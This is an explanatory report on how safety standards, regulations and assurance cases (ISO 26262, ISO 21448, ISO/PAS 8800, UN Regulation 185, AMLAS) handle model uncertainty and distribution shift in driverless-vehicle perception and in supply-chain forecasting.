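# Safety assurance for machine learning in autonomous vehicles and supply chains: how risk frameworks handle model uncertainty

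## What do safety assurance, risk and model uncertainty mean for vehicles and supply chains?

Safety assurance is the branch of engineering concerned with showing that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. It developed around aircraft, nuclear reactors, railways and cars. Its record in aviation is very good, with a fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, estimates that at this rate a person could expect to take one flight a day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

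Machine learning fits a function to examples instead of having a programmer write rules. An automated driving system (ADS), meaning the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged, uses such functions to find the objects around a vehicle and predict where they will go. Retailers and manufacturers use them to forecast demand and decide how much to order. Both the driving systems and the companies have to act on outputs that may be wrong, in conditions that may have changed since the training data was collected. Vehicle developers face formal demands to justify their systems, while supply-chain planners mostly manage the same problem with spare stock, cautious optimisation and general risk management.

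### Two decision chains

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical driving system as a pipeline of modules. Cameras, radar, lidar (laser ranging) and satellite positioning supply raw measurements. Perception turns these into a list of objects, each with a class, position and velocity, and marks the drivable area. Prediction estimates each road user's path several seconds ahead. Planning then picks a trajectory for the vehicle, and control converts it into steering, throttle and braking commands. An error in one module affects the modules after it, so if perception misses a cyclist, planning picks a trajectory as if the cyclist weren't there.

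Some developers now train these stages jointly, so that information flows between them during learning. According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), classical modular designs still dominate among deployed vehicles, but modular versions of the joint approach are emerging in industry. In its own account, *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the robotaxi operator Waymo describes a driver, a simulator and a "critic" that evaluates the driving, all built on one foundation model (a large network that serves many tasks). The choice of design matters for assurance because engineers can check the intermediate results of separate modules, such as the object list, one at a time.

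In supply chains the usual arrangement has two stages, which *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) calls "predict-then-optimize". Past sales, prices, promotions and calendar dates go into a forecasting model. An ordering policy combines the forecast with current stock and with the costs of having too much or too little, and the result is an order. The timing is important. In the model of *A Predict-then-Correct Loop Based on Few-Shot Continuous Contextual Bandit for Demand Forecasting* (2026), a retailer checks stock and outstanding orders at the start of period t, orders a quantity q, and receives the goods only after a lead time of L periods. Net stock I therefore follows

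I(t+1) = I(t) + q(t−L) − y(t),

where y is the demand that appears by the end of the period. Each unit left over costs h and each unit short costs b. Today's order has to meet a demand that lies at least L periods away.

*ORPR* (2025) describes how JD.com, the Chinese online retailer, runs its production system on such periodic reviews, with targets for the share of days without a stockout and the number of days' demand held in stock. Some firms have merged the stages here too. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) lists work at JD.com and Alibaba, and experiments at Amazon, in which a model produces the order directly.

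So in both chains, a learned estimate feeds a decision. But a retailer can read its current stock from a database, though the record may contain mistakes, whereas an ADS has to infer its current situation many times a second before it can predict anything.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Statisticians usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or noise that more training data would not remove, such as whether a pedestrian at the kerb steps out now or waits, or how many customers want an umbrella next Tuesday. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and suitable data or a better model could reduce it. It affects a detector trained on only a handful of images of a certain road sign, or a forecast for a product with no sales history. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that the boundary between the two depends on the model.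 Swings in ice-cream sales look like noise in a model without temperature data, but adding that data makes them partly predictable.

Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this is too loose, with a small construction. Suppose a hidden fair coin J decides the label in region 1, but all the training data come from region 0, where labels are coin flips that have nothing to do with J. The standard decomposition of the uncertainty about a label Y in region 1, given data D, is

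H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D),

with the aleatoric part first and the epistemic part second. The first term is zero, since anyone who knew J would know Y. The second stays at log 2, one full bit, however many samples from region 0 arrive. A single observation from region 1 removes it.

The example is deliberately extreme, but Young also considers the case where a small fraction η of the data comes from region 1. Uncertainty then falls, but the number of samples needed grows as 1/η. If one image in 100,000 shows snow, a developer needs on the order of hundreds of thousands of images to reduce uncertainty about snow by much. Likewise, a retailer learns almost nothing about the effect of a half-price offer from another year of full-price sales. This is why the word "suitable" matters in the definition above.

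### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data behind a model and the data it meets in use. Write x for the input, y for the outcome, p for probabilities in the training data and q for probabilities in service. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives compact definitions of the three standard forms:

- covariate shift: q(x) differs from p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x);
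- prior probability shift: q(y) differs from p(y), while q(x | y) = p(x | y);
- concept shift: q(y | x) differs from p(y | x), while q(x) = p(x).

Three of the examples in the table below come from the literature. The night-time case is from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), the promotion that becomes common is from *DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026), and the promotion that loses its effect is from *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026). The rest are illustrations.

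| What changes | Vehicle | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (covariate shift) | A vision model trained on daytime images runs at night | A promotion that used to be rare becomes common |
| Class frequencies (prior probability shift) | Cyclists form a much larger share of road users in a new city, though each cyclist looks the same as before | Late deliveries rise from 5% to 20% of all deliveries, with the same mix of routes and carriers among them |
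| Relation between input and outcome (concept shift) | After a change in the law, pedestrians standing in the same posture at a crossing step out where they used to wait | A 20% price cut used to multiply demand by 2.5 and now multiplies it by only 1.6 |

Katz's hypothetical example shows why a shift can go unnoticed. A store that normally sells 1,000 units stocks 2,500 for a promotion and sells 1,600, leaving 900 unsold. Total demand over the year may still look stable, because the model predicts too much during promotions and too little outside them. No software fault occurs and no alarm goes off, but an analyst who separates the errors made during promotions from the rest finds the problem at once.

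Real changes seldom fit the definitions neatly. Hodge and colleagues classify the case of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain as covariate shift, because the vehicles, weather and road layout all differ. That seems right but incomplete, because the relation between position and direction changes as well. On an ordinary two-way road, traffic in the lane to the driver's left is oncoming in the United States but travels the same way as the driver in Britain.

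### Rare events and unforeseen ones

Developers know that a rare type of event can happen, even though they seldom see it, so they can try to estimate its frequency and can collect or simulate more examples. They can't do either for an unforeseen event, because it belongs to a category that nobody wrote down.

The traffic signs in Hodge and colleagues' review show how this distinction differs from the one between inputs inside and outside the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an ADS is designed to work. A sign that is legal in Europe but appears in only a few training images is inside a European car's ODD, although the car's model has not learned the sign well. A Chinese sign is outside that ODD. Both are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning that they are unlike the model's training data, but neither is really unforeseen. The European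 sign is just rare, and the developer could have added more examples of it to the training set, while the Chinese sign was left out by choice. A type of vehicle that did not exist when the team wrote the ODD would be unforeseen, and it could appear on a road well inside the ODD.

Supply chains also face both foreseen and unforeseen risks. Every large buyer knows that suppliers sometimes go bankrupt. As an example of an unforeseen risk, Alam and colleagues describe a grocery chain's system in the spring of 2020 that kept issuing forecasts with unchanged confidence while demand for toilet paper and frozen food moved far outside anything in its history. They do not name the chain, so the example illustrates the problem but is weak evidence for it. Epidemiologists had also foreseen a pandemic even if the forecasting team had not, so whether an event counts as unforeseen depends on whose expectations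 are considered.

### What counts as risk

Safety engineers define harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. The National Academies committee, adapting an international guide for standards writers, defines safety as a state in which this risk is below a tolerable level, which society must set and which varies by context. On this view, no system is simply safe or unsafe, and some risk, called residual risk, always remains after all safety measures have been taken.

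ISO 31000, the international guideline on risk management, defines risk more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the European Union's rail agency, reproduces this definition with its notes, which define an effect as any deviation from the expected, positive or negative. Under ISO 31000, an empty shampoo shelf is a risk even though it isn't a safety risk, and so in principle is demand strong enough to bring both extra revenue and a stockout. This definition suits supply chains, where managers weigh losses against gains in money. It fits vehicle safety less well, because a faster journey is also a favourable deviation, and few people would accept injuries in exchange for minutes saved.

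There is some pressure to broaden the vehicle definitions. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) note in *What's Really Different with AI?* that many technical standards tie risk to physical harm, while broader accounts include harm to other things people value, such as when a driverless car obstructs an emergency crew without hitting anyone.

### Claim, argument and evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. When the property is acceptable safety, engineers call it a safety case. Here is a toy version with invented numbers:

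- Claim: below 50 km/h, in daylight and dry weather, the vehicle can stop for a pedestrian who is standing in its lane.
- Argument: the vehicle needs 25 metres to stop from that speed, and its detector finds pedestrians at 40 metres or more.
- Evidence: brake tests on a dry track, and detector results on 20,000 labelled daylight images from the streets where the vehicle will operate.

The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and people tend to skip it. In this example, it relies on the unstated assumption that the 20,000 images resemble what the camera will see next year. The brake tests rely on a similar assumption about tyres and road surfaces, but engineers have measured braking for a century and know fairly well which conditions change it. Nobody has a comparable list of the conditions that change a neural network's performance. Burton and Herd, whose work Nolte and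 colleagues build on, call the remaining doubt about a claim "assurance uncertainty".

The same structure can be used for supply chains. A retailer could claim that stock will cover demand in 95% of ordering periods, argue from the forecast errors of the past two years, and attach the records. As with vehicles, the weak point would be the assumption that future errors will resemble past ones.

### Why learned functions strain software assurance

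Conventional assurance for critical software starts from a specification. Engineers write requirements for the system, break them down into requirements for each component, and write the code. They then test from the components up to the whole system, checking each level against its requirements. A reviewer can trace a line of braking code to the requirement it serves. For some components, engineers can prove that the code meets its specification.

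Pedestrian detectors are trained from examples because no one can define, in terms of pixel values, which images contain a pedestrian. The National Academies committee concludes that the specification for a learned component "is a set of training examples". This specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible image, so safety rests on the hope that the learned function behaves smoothly between the examples. The function can still be wrong even if the training program has no bugs for a reviewer to find. Reviewers cannot read the network's millions or billions of parameters for gaps as they can read code, and mathematical proofs of robustness cover only narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks.

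The remaining option is testing, which can also mislead. The committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely heavily on snow in the background. The system would have passed if the test pictures had come from the same source as the training pictures. Ordinary training also minimises the average error, so it tends to favour accuracy on common cases over rare ones, and in traffic the rare cases may be the fatal ones.

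To show the size of the gap, the committee compares a 5% error rate, which counts as excellent on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark, with the failure rates below one in a billion that critical subsystems can have to meet. The comparison should not be taken as a measurement, because one misclassified photograph is not a dangerous failure. A vehicle sees the same pedestrian in many successive frames, often through several sensors, and most of its errors concern objects it was never going to hit. However, errors in successive frames tend to occur together, so repetition helps less than multiplying the error rates would suggest. The committee concludes that statistical learning alone will not close the gap and that the rest of the system has to allow for faulty perception, and this conclusion does not depend on the exact figures.

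Nolte and colleagues argue that engineers blame machine learning for too many safety problems. Developers of a hand-coded driving system could not foresee every traffic situation either, and they would also have to describe the environment, record their assumptions and watch for violations after release. ISO 21448, a vehicle standard for hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, applies to hand-written functions as much as learned ones. Nolte and colleagues do consider three problems specific to learned components: whether datasets are sufficient, how opaque the network is, and how sharply outputs can change after a slight change of input. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, is intended to cover these. The division seems sound, but the two groups of problems overlap in practice, because an engineer who cannot list the situations on the road cannot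 tell whether a dataset covers them.

### Where the sectors differ

A bad driving decision can injure passengers and people outside the vehicle who never agreed to take part. A bad supply chain order mostly just loses the firm money and inconveniences the customer. The safety definition of risk still fits supply chains in exceptional cases, such as when a hospital runs out of a drug.

Vehicles and supply chains also differ in how quickly their decisions become irreversible. A car travelling at 50 km/h reaches an unidentified object 100 metres ahead in about seven seconds. Within that time it can slow down and look again, as the National Academies committee recommends, and the planner can keep revising its choice until the car can no longer stop in time. An order develops over days or weeks, and a buyer may be able to cancel it, send the goods to another warehouse or sell them at a discount.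 Overstocking can therefore be corrected, although Alam and colleagues warn that this can take weeks.

For statistical purposes, the most important difference between supply chains and vehicles is the feedback they provide. Each product in each store yields a forecast error in every period, and the M5 retail dataset that Alam and colleagues use holds more than 30,000 such series. A planner soon learns whether the forecasts run high, unless stock ran out, in which case sales records understate demand. An ADS also gets rapid feedback on small predictions, such as where a pedestrian will be a second later. It gets almost none on severe crashes, and if it fails to detect an object that the car never comes near, the error may go unnoticed unless somebody reviews the recordings.

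Regular feedback can still come too late to help. Katz imagines a travel forecaster whose model assumes that 60% of final demand is booked by 30 days before arrival. Travellers begin to book later, and the true share drops to 40%. With 400 bookings, the model predicts a total of about 670, when 1,000 people are coming. The forecaster would learn of the mistake from the final count a month later, too late to arrange rooms and staff for the extra guests. Comparing the booking dates with last year's would reveal it immediately.

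## What do vehicle safety standards and regulations demand when a model is uncertain?

Severe crashes give the developer of a driving system little feedback, so engineers and regulators look for reasons to trust the vehicle before it carries passengers. Standards describe good engineering practice. They come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, although courts and authorities often treat them as a measure of the state of the art. Regulations determine whether a manufacturer may sell the vehicle.

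### How the standards divide the work

Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian who crosses in front of a low sun. ISO 26262 applies if a chip in the camera has failed, while ISO 21448 applies if the camera works as designed but glare hides the pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for the neural network, which may have been trained on too few images taken against the sun. UL 4600 covers the safety case for the whole vehicle, and ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on developing an automated driving system from design to testing.

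Under ISO 26262 (2018), engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. These ratings give a grade from A to D. Total loss of braking on a motorway gets a D, and hardware with that grade usually has to fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard prescribes careful development methods for it instead of a failure rate. Removing the human driver makes many grades worse because nobody in the car can step in. However, the failure-rate target covers only broken hardware, so a detector running on working chips can repeatedly miss pedestrians without breaching it.

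ISO 21448 (2022) fills this gap by covering the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. A functional insufficiency is a limit of specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing has broken, such as a camera's weakness in glare. A triggering condition, such as low sun, causes the insufficiency to produce hazardous behaviour. The standard sorts all driving scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. If the team has not thought about low sun at crossings, that scenario is unknown and hazardous. When a test car brakes too late in the evening sun, the scenario becomes known but is still hazardous. The team then adds a lidar check, makes the car drive more slowly towards the sun, and repeats the test until the car passes, which makes the scenario known and not hazardous. The fourth area contains unknown scenarios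 that are not hazardous, such as meeting a bus in an unusual colour.

The developer has to reduce the known hazardous area and show that the unknown hazardous area is small enough. Nobody can count unknown scenarios, so teams drive varied routes, randomise simulations and search for odd combinations of conditions, then estimate how many unknown scenarios remain from how often new ones appear. This works only if the test routes resemble the roads where the cars will run, so distribution shift undermines the estimate as well as the model. When a component is learned, a scenario is "known and not hazardous" only for a particular version of the network. Retraining the detector on low-sun images may change how it behaves in fog, so the team has to recheck the fog scenarios.

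ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, turns a safety requirement on the vehicle into requirements on the network and its data. If the car must detect pedestrians at 40 metres, the team has to work out what miss rate is acceptable, under which conditions, and what the training and test sets must contain to support that. The document treats datasets much like physical parts, which must be specified, checked for defects and version-controlled. Researchers have already applied it to a stop-sign detector. ISO/PAS 8800 is a Publicly Available Specification, which requires less agreement among ISO members than a full standard. ISO must later confirm, convert or withdraw it.

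UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists many topics and known pitfalls that a safety case has to address. Developers may depart from many of these items if they give a reason, and an independent assessor checks whether the argument is coherent. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, covers Level 3 systems, where a human must take over when the system requests it, and Level 4 systems, which must reach a safe state without help.

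| Document | Distribution shift | Unknown scenarios | Residual risk | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | No specific rule; monitoring in service looks for faults | Out of scope unless something has failed | Target failure rates for hardware, prescribed methods for software | How to apply software methods to a neural network |
| ISO 21448 | Monitoring in service, and a new assessment when conditions change | Evidence that few hazardous ones remain | Must meet acceptance criteria | The criteria, the test methods and the amount of testing |
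| ISO/PAS 8800 | Data that cover the intended inputs, and measures for inputs that differ in service | Analysis of gaps in the data and of how the network generalises | An argument that the network's remaining errors are tolerable in the vehicle | Metrics, thresholds and the size of datasets |
| UL 4600 | The safety case must deal with changes in the world, and measurements in service must test its assumptions | A process for finding surprises and learning from them | An argument that the risk is acceptable | What level of risk counts as acceptable |
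| ISO/TS 5083 | Monitoring after release | Builds on ISO 21448 | Guidance on choosing acceptance criteria | The criterion and its value |

The last column contains most of the numbers that a sceptical outsider would want. None of these documents states how many low-sun images are enough, or how often a detector may miss a pedestrian. The answers depend on the sensors, the speed and the other safeguards in the car, so any fixed figure would be wrong for most designs. But a developer can also use this freedom to choose a weak threshold, which will stand unless an assessor or a regulator objects.

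### The two UN regulations

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body in Geneva, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Both contain the same requirements, and there are two texts only because countries belong to different treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale and the other parties recognise the approval. The United States, Canada and China belong instead to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. The 1998 agreement also suits the American system, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

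*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, analyses the January 2026 draft. The draft requires a manufacturer to have a safety management system, meaning a set of company processes that control safety from development to operation, with regular internal and external audits. The manufacturer must describe the vehicle's operational design domain and write a safety case showing that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk, supported by simulation, track tests and tests on real roads. After release, it must monitor the fleet, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and use what it learns to update its hazard analysis. The vehicle must record safety data for later investigation.

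For the pedestrian in the low sun, this means that the manufacturer has to identify glare as a hazard, argue that the car copes with it, and keep checking in service. The regulation doesn't set a required detection rate. Sidley notes that the performance requirements are qualitative, for example that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that the texts rely more on company processes, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), an entry in an online catalogue of vehicle rules.

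Regulators pay particular attention to simulation because it is the only place where developers can stage thousands of dangerous encounters, and because a simulator is itself a model that may be wrong. If simulated sunlight doesn't affect the camera as real sunlight does, a million successful runs prove little about glare. Under the January draft, authorities assess whether the simulation tools are credible and may require more tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June 2026 proposal to amend the global regulation so that manufacturers would have to document the scope of every simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

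Definitions also affect what a manufacturer must consider. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* records that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts wondered whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to a later meeting. A developer who leaves animals such as deer out of the scenario list will probably collect few pictures of them.

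### Legal status and guidance

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, despite the June vote. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force when that period ends, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The agreement has 62 parties, so 13 would have to object to block it. This seems unlikely, because more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and all of those voted in favour, according to The Korea Herald. A party that objects, or gives notice that it won't apply the regulation from the start, will not be bound by it when it enters into force.

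Global Technical Regulation No. 26 needs no such waiting period, but it does not bind manufacturers by itself. Each party to the 1998 agreement must start its own process to put some or all of the text into national law. A country that finds it cannot do so sends WP.29 a written notice explaining why, according to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety agency.

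The working party that drafted both texts has also written a guidance document, dated 13 November 2026, and submitted it to the WP.29 session of 16 to 20 November. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the document helps with applying the rules to particular vehicles and with the evidence for each requirement, including how to structure a safety case. Its purpose is to stop one authority from accepting a weak argument that another would reject. It cannot make the requirements stricter, since a draft from May offered explanations and examples "without introducing new obligations", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

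Several questions about uncertain models are still open. A UN group plans to submit a reference document on artificial intelligence in vehicles to the WP.29 session of June 2027, and GlobalAutoRegs lists "uncertainties and safety margins" among the unresolved issues in using virtual tests instead of physical ones. Japan has proposed a review of the rules for end-to-end systems, where one model handles everything from perception to decision. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group responsible for the two regulations expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts by January 2029. Manufacturers will therefore be building safety cases for some years while the authorities decide how to judge them.

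### Europe, China and the United States

Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has set the European Union's approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. It requires manufacturers to define acceptance criteria for the residual risk, and a footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per 500 million kilometres at an average of 50 km/h. Manufacturers may use a different measure if they can show that the risk is still reasonable.

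These rules allow only 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift that limit for the easiest case, cars that park themselves. In return, stricter requirements limit the car to 30 km/h and oblige it to avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. At parking speed a car can stop within a few metres, so such an absolute rule is at least conceivable. Testers place an object behind a curve, on a ramp or in the middle of a parking space, and the car has to stop in front of it.

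The regulation defines this test object as the smallest vulnerable road user "that the AVP feature is able to detect", where AVP stands for automated valet parking, and the manufacturer specifies its size. This is a weakness, because a manufacturer whose sensors fail to detect a crawling infant could declare a larger object and pass the scripted test. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand further scenarios, so it can close this gap if it notices it. The regulation also contains a rare rule about an uncertain estimate. If a positioning error makes the car appear to have left its permitted area, but the car then confirms that it is still inside, it may continue its trip. The error does not count as a reason for a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop that limits the danger.

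China has gone further than the UN texts. *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a notice from SESEC, a European standardisation office in China, reports that GB 44721-2026 takes effect on 1 July 2027. It replaces a voluntary standard from 2024 (Xiao and Ge, 2026, *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*). The authorities will review the company's safety processes, audit its safety file and have a third party confirm the results in simulation, on a test track and on the road. The standard sets requirements for specific scenarios drawn from Chinese traffic, which leaves less to the manufacturer than the global regulation does. It does not cover automatic parking, where the EU is starting its large-scale approvals. The ministry in charge also wants stronger rules on training and informing users, to prevent misuse (Xinhua, 2026,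 *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*).

No US federal rule requires a safety case. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with a regulation based on a manufacturer's argument that its vehicle is safe. Sidley expects that the United States "almost certainly will not" write the UN text into its own rules. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, last issued in 2017, and will release draft chapters one at a time for public comment, according to *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases, safety management and testing methods among the possible chapters, and gives 31 July 2027 as the closing date for comments, which NHTSA may extend. American developers may follow the UN approach anyway, if only to avoid preparing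 different evidence for each market.

### When is the remaining risk acceptable?

All of these texts depend on some idea of acceptable risk, and three are in use. The ISO standards call a risk unreasonable when society would judge it unacceptable in the given context according to its moral values. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the UN draft required a system both to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The third idea, positive risk balance, requires that automated driving cause less harm overall than human driving. A German government ethics commission made this a condition for licensing in 2017.

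Positive risk balance compares the system with existing traffic, including drivers who are drunk, exhausted or reading messages. A competent and careful driver does none of that, so matching one is a higher standard. It is less clear how to apply this standard. In May 2026 Britain proposed that manufacturers should explain how they determine and use the concept, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) mentions two approaches, one based on a reference driver and the other on behaviour. A manufacturer could model a careful driver and compare outcomes, or it could list what careful drivers do, such as slowing down near a school, and check that the car does the same.

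A hypothetical city shows how far the criteria can diverge. Its human drivers cause 10 serious-injury crashes per 100 million kilometres overall, while the careful ones cause 4. The overall rate includes 0.1 crashes per 100 million kilometres in which the injured person uses a wheelchair. The city receives applications to operate three automated systems.

| System | Serious-injury crashes per 100 million km | Of these, crashes injuring wheelchair users | Positive risk balance (below 10) | Competent and careful driver (4 or fewer) | No unreasonable risk |
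|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.1 | Pass | Fail | Open to dispute |
| B | 3 | 1 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| C | 12 | 0.1 | Fail | Fail on crash rate, pass on behaviour | Fail |

System A makes the city safer but drives worse than a careful person. Whether its risk is unreasonable depends partly on what else the developer could do at an acceptable cost. System C does everything a careful driver would do in the scripted scenarios. Outside those scenarios, it brakes hard for objects that aren't there and other cars rear-end it, so a purely behavioural check would miss its main fault.

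System B has by far the best total, but it injures wheelchair users ten times as often as human drivers do, because its detector's training data included very few of them. The total is still a serious argument for approval, since every 100 million kilometres driven by people instead of system B means seven more serious crashes. But the developer knows about the fault and could keep most of that benefit by slowing the cars at crossings while it collects better data. A risk that falls mainly on people who were already vulnerable, and that could be removed with little loss of benefit, is hard to call reasonable. The verdict would be less obvious if no remedy existed.

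The table also assumes that the rates are known exactly. If B's figure came from three crashes in 100 million kilometres of driving, the usual 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 0.6 to 8.8. The whole interval is below 10, so the evidence supports a positive risk balance, but it does not show that B is as good as a careful driver, because 8.8 is more than twice the permitted 4. None of the three criteria specifies how confident a developer must be, so a regulator who accepts the best estimate will approve some vehicles that a regulator who uses the upper end of the interval would reject.

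### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo's paper *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) sets out twelve criteria the company uses to approve a new version of its driving software. They include the handling of hardware faults, cybersecurity, collision avoidance, predicted collision risk and how much a vehicle impedes other traffic. Reviewers consider the results together before release, so a low predicted collision risk isn't enough on its own. Under a scheme like this, reviewers could hold back system B because of concerns about wheelchair users, even if it did very well on predicted collisions.

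Two of the criteria compare the system with human drivers, much as the regulations do. For predicted collision risk, Waymo estimates how often and how severely the new version would crash and compares this with human crash data. For collision avoidance, it compares the system with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the conflict, a stricter standard than most real drivers could meet. In simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes that Waymo reported in 2022, the model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's system avoided 75%. Waymo ran these simulations itself while selling the service, so they are more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence of how safe the cars are.

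The paper explains what Waymo compares but does not give the thresholds a release must meet, such as how far it must outperform the model driver or how much statistical uncertainty Waymo accepts. Under Regulation No. 185, an approval authority could demand these figures when it examines the safety case. In the United States, the new guidance would let Waymo decide whether to disclose them.

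## How is a safety case for a learned perception component built?

A driverless vehicle's safety case includes claims about the neural networks that detect objects, and the authority examining the case has to judge those claims. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building this part of the case, and teams have applied it in cars, aerospace and hospitals. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) divide the method into six stages that run alongside development. For each stage, they provide an argument template that the team fills in with details of its own component.

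| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component meets the safety requirements that the vehicle's designers gave it, in the environment they described | Descriptions of the vehicle, its environment and the component |
| 2. Safety requirements | The requirements on the network capture the intent of those on the component | Expert review, or simulation of a system that obeys them |
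| 3. Data | The data are good enough to develop and verify the network | Justified data requirements, and checks of the datasets against them |
| 4. Model learning | The development approach is suitable, and the chosen model meets its requirements on the developers' own test data | Development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that played no part in development | Independent tests, and mathematical proofs where these are possible |
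| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the vehicle | Tests on the vehicle's hardware, and monitoring in service |

A failure at one stage often sends the team back to an earlier one. If the network fails in fog during verification, for example, the team may have to revise a requirement and collect more foggy images. The first stage includes an explicit assumption that the vehicle's hazard analysis has produced the right safety requirements. If the analysts overlooked a hazard, the car can be dangerous even if all six claims are true.

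In January 2025, BSI, the British standards body, published *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example that applies ISO/PAS 8800, the document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, to a stop-sign detector. Its steps are nearly the same as those of AMLAS, which Hawkins helped develop, except that the BSI report ends after verification. It is a teaching example that goes through the process once, so its gaps don't show that any real car is unsafe, but a reviewer would have to look for the same gaps in a real safety case.

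### What the vehicle needs from the detector

In the example, a camera sends images to a network, which draws a box around each sign and labels it. The results go into a database of nearby objects, together with information from other sensors, and a decision component uses the database to control the car. The analysts first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. They then consider how many signs the car will meet, how many frames the camera takes of each, and how far away the car must start to brake. Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

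- the component detects a stop sign, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres on the planned path;
- where there is no stop sign, it rarely detects one;
- it places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The report does not give the acceptable number of misses or show how it leads to the 95% requirement. This omission matters because the car can tolerate a missed frame but not a missed sign, and a per-frame rate is a poor measure of missed signs. The table shows three hypothetical detectors that all meet the 95% requirement exactly, assuming the camera takes 20 frames as the car approaches a sign.

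| How the misses are distributed | Chance of missing a sign in all 20 frames | Expected misses per 100 signs |
|---|---|---|
| Each frame is independent | 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶ | Practically 0 |
| The detector never finds 1% of signs, and misses about 4% of frames at random for the rest | 1% | 1 |
| Misses are fully correlated, so the detector finds a sign in every frame or in none | 5% | 5 |

Real detectors fall between the first row and the last. A sign half hidden by a hedge will still be half hidden a tenth of a second later, so the first row is far too optimistic. The second row is more plausible, but a developer who looks only at the frame score cannot tell the two rows apart.

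To answer this point, the developer would record, for each approach to a sign, whether the system confirmed the sign while the car could still stop comfortably. If the system did so for about 3,000 different signs without a miss, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. Repeated frames of the same sign add little evidence.

The requirement on false detections has a simpler defect in its wording. Where no stop sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This almost certainly means that the component must correctly report no sign more than 99% of the time, since Paterson and colleagues use the same example and set the limit at less than 1% in each frame. Read literally, though, the requirement allows false detections in up to 99% of frames, and an engineer might also take the figure as a limit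 on the network's confidence score. Rewording it would fix the problem, but a supplier who tested against the wrong reading could produce a report that looks valid even though the detector is useless.

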